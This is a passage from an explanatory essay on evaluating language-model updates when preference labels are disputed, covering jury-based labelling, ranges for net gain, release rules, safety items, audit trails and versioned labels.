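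*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that makes the choice of raters explicit. The method trains a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men, and the system draws annotators who fit, predicts their votes and combines them into a verdict. It repeats this with many juries to see how often the verdict changes.

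Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for detecting toxic comments. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original dataset implied, and using them changed 14% of the classifications. The method also predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

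For a disputed flip, the developer could report how juries of beginners and experts are predicted to vote. But individuals can be hard to predict. In the LeWiDi contest, the best system got 28.9% of individual people's judgments about irony wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. Everyone in the contest's tests had also appeared in its training data, so the contest didn't test how well the systems would predict new people.

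Group membership is often a poor guide to an individual's opinion too. Xu and Jurgens report that demographic differences matter in judgments of toxicity but don't consistently explain disagreement on less socially sensitive tasks. The winning LeWiDi team found that examples of a person's earlier judgments improved predictions a lot, while demographic details added almost nothing. It therefore makes sense to report results by group only when there is a reason to expect a difference. It also makes sense to choose the groups before seeing the results, because a developer who tries 20 ways of dividing the raters will probably find a group that prefers the update.

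### Sorting the flips

None of these methods tells a developer what to do with a particular flip. The following procedure combines them with the checks from earlier sections:

1. **Confirm that the flip is stable.** Run both versions again under the same conditions. If an LLM judge picks the winner, show it the two responses in both orders, since Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, finds that judges can favour a position and react to small changes in the prompt. Record flips that don't recur as unstable, and leave them out of the later steps.
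2. **Have people judge the pair again without knowing which version chose what.** Include flips in both directions and random controls, and ask reviewers which responses they accept, which they prefer and why.
3. **Check the label's date and policy.** This shows whether a label that reviewers reject was a mistake from the start or has become outdated.
4. **File the flip as a regression, a correction or contested, and keep the evidence.** Anyone who later doubts the decision should be able to read the votes and reasons behind it.

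A flip belongs in the contested file only if reviewers still disagree after the facts are settled. Kraus and Kroll distinguish tasks with an observable answer, such as counting words, from tasks that draw on people's beliefs and experiences. If reviewers disagree about whether a summary is under 100 words, someone should count the words. The pharmacist's objection can also be checked, so it should go to another expert.

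For the pet prompt, with an LLM judge as the system under test, the record might look like this:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stored label | The list of punishments is better; date and instructions unknown |
| Flip | The old judge chose the list and the new one chose the refusal |
| Stability | The old judge chose the refusal in 2 of 20 runs and the new one in 19 of 20, with the order swapped in half of them |
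| Blind review | Of ten people, four accept only the refusal, three only the list, and three both |
| Reasons | "The measures are mild and the owner asked what is acceptable"; "any such list encourages people to hurt animals" |
| Current policy | Doesn't mention mild physical restraint |
| Filed as | Contested |

If the company later adds a rule about restraint, it can find this record and review the flip again.

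### A range instead of a single number

The earlier calculations for the 1,000-pair example assumed that every pair had a better response, which gave 80 true gains and 20 true losses. Suppose the review finds that 20 of those gains and five of those losses are in fact contested. The 100 flips then divide as follows:

| Result of review | Negative flips | Positive flips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
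| New answer is worse | 13 regressions | 2 regressions that wrong labels had hidden | 15 |
| New answer is better | 9 legitimate corrections | 51 confirmed gains | 60 |
| Reviewers remain divided | 7 contested | 18 contested | 25 |
| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

With G clear gains, L clear losses and C contested flips on N pairs, the net gain lies between

(G − L − C) / N and (G − L + C) / N.

The lower figure counts every contested flip as a loss, and the upper figure counts every one as a gain. The net gain is therefore between (60 − 15 − 25)/1,000 and (60 − 15 + 25)/1,000, or 2.0 to 7.0 percentage points. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) uses a related approach to estimate a range for a model's performance when testers only partly know which items have more than one correct response.

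Many teams would drop the contested pairs instead. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), which builds a test of how well reward models judge AI agents, discards cases that remain ambiguous after extra review. That may be reasonable for a new test. In the example, dropping the contested pairs would give a net gain of 45 on 975 pairs, or 4.6 points, and readers would not learn that a quarter of the flips were in doubt.

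The team can also use the reviewers' votes to report where in the range the result probably falls. If 56% of reviewers, on average, preferred the new answer on the 25 contested pairs, each pair adds 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12 to the net gain. Together they add three, for a total of 4.8 points. This total measures how well the update matches the reviewers' tastes, so it depends on who they were.

The range reflects uncertainty about the labels but not the sampling variation from which pairs are in the test. At the lower end there are 60 gains and 40 losses, which gives a McNemar statistic of (40 − 60)²/100 = 4.0, just above the usual threshold of 3.84. Adding a 95% margin for sampling at each end widens the range to about 0.0 to 8.9 points. The update is still probably an improvement, but the evidence is much weaker than it was with the uncorrected labels, which gave a McNemar statistic of 17.6.

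### Using the range to decide on a release

A simple release rule is to accept an update if the whole range is above zero and reject it if the whole range is below zero. If the range includes zero, the contested flips decide the result, and someone has to read them:

| Update | Clear gains | Clear losses | Contested | Net gain on 1,000 pairs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 60 | 15 | 25 | 2.0 to 7.0 points | Release |
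| A smaller improvement | 30 | 20 | 25 | −1.5 to 3.5 points | Review the contested flips |
| A decline | 15 | 45 | 20 | −5.0 to −1.0 points | Hold back |

In the middle case, more reviewers may not help, because the people involved want different things. Whoever is responsible for the product has to decide which preferences it should serve. The team should write this decision down as policy so that it can judge the next update by the same standard.

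A net gain is the wrong measure for items where a mistake could injure someone. Sixty better recipes don't make up for one answer that tells someone who has been drinking to try driving. A stricter rule could send every contested flip on a safety item to a specialist first, and block the release if even one regression on a safety item is confirmed, however large the gain elsewhere.

When a safety flip is contested, specialists should compare how serious the possible harm is on each side rather than assume the old answer is safe. On the pet prompt, people object to both the old list and the new refusal. If the refusal is wrong, an owner misses some useful advice, but if the list is wrong, an animal may get hurt. A rule that blocks any contested change would keep the list and the greater risk.

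Safety items also need a larger test. If 1,000 pairs include only 40 about safety and none of the 40 is a regression, the true regression rate on safety items could still be as high as 7%. A developer worried about rare but serious failures would need hundreds or thousands of safety items, not just the few in a general test.

### Hiding regressions among contested flips

A team under pressure to release could report inconvenient regressions as contested. This is a serious objection, since one or two sympathetic reviewers are enough to turn a clear loss into a split vote.

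The range offers some protection against a team that hides regressions by calling them contested. Suppose the team in the example moves ten of its 15 regressions into the contested file. There are now 60 gains, five losses and 35 contested flips, and the range runs from 2.0 to 9.0 points. The lower end hasn't moved, because it already counts contested flips as losses, so the change doesn't help the team pass a release rule based on the lower end. But the middle of the range rises from 4.5 to 5.5 points, and the published number of regressions, which is what many readers will notice, falls from 15 to five.

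The team could cap contested flips in advance at, say, 30% of all flips, perhaps based on the share in earlier reviews. Above that limit, it would have to bring in new reviewers or count the excess as regressions. A cap that is too low would push reviewers into false verdicts, so the team should raise it if independent reviewers keep finding more real disagreement than it allows.

It also helps to compare how often negative and positive flips are contested. In the honest version of the example, 7 of the 29 negative flips (24%) and 18 of the 71 positive ones (25%) are contested. If the ten regressions relabelled as contested were all negative flips, the share among negative flips would rise to 59%. There could be an innocent explanation, but an outsider would know to check the contested negative flips.

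Outsiders can check this only if the team publishes its verdict on each item. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including the results of manual reviews and a second score on any cleaner part of the test. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing the main finding of its SWE-Bench Pro audit without the labels for individual tasks. Without these labels, outsiders cannot tell which of a model's failures OpenAI discounted.

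The trail for each flip should include each reviewer's vote and reason, the policy version, and any change to the filing after the first decision. Publishing the prompts can spoil a test because future models may learn the answers. The team can instead release the votes under item numbers and show the full text to an outside auditor.

### Comparing versions after the labels change

Another objection is that new labels make it impossible to follow progress. If last year's model scored 70% on the original test and this year's scores 75% on the corrected one, some or all of the difference may come from the corrections. A company could also revise its labels shortly before every launch and report steady improvement.

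The answer is to give each set of labels a version number and score both models on both versions. Suppose the old model in the example agreed with 700 of the original 1,000 labels. The update lost 29 and gained 71, so it agreed with 742. The review changed labels only on pairs that flipped, which gives

| Labels | Old model | New model | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% | 74.2% | 4.2 points |
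| Revised | 68.6% to 71.1% | 73.1% to 75.6% | 2.0 to 7.0 points |

Each row shows the effect of the update under one set of labels, and each column shows the effect of the relabelling on one model. Comparing the old model's 70.0% with the new model's best possible 75.6% would mix the two effects and give a gain of 5.6 points, which does not occur under either set of labels. The ends of the two models' ranges also come in pairs. If all the contested flips are resolved in the new model's favour, it scores 75.6% and the old one scores 68.6%.

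If the two rows point in opposite directions, the team should report both and explain which labels caused the difference.

A team that wants to score old models on new labels needs to store their answers, because the developer may have retired the models by then. For fixed pairs, the team needs to record which response each version preferred. If the models write fresh outputs, it has to keep the full texts so that new reviewers can compare a retired model's answer with its replacement's.
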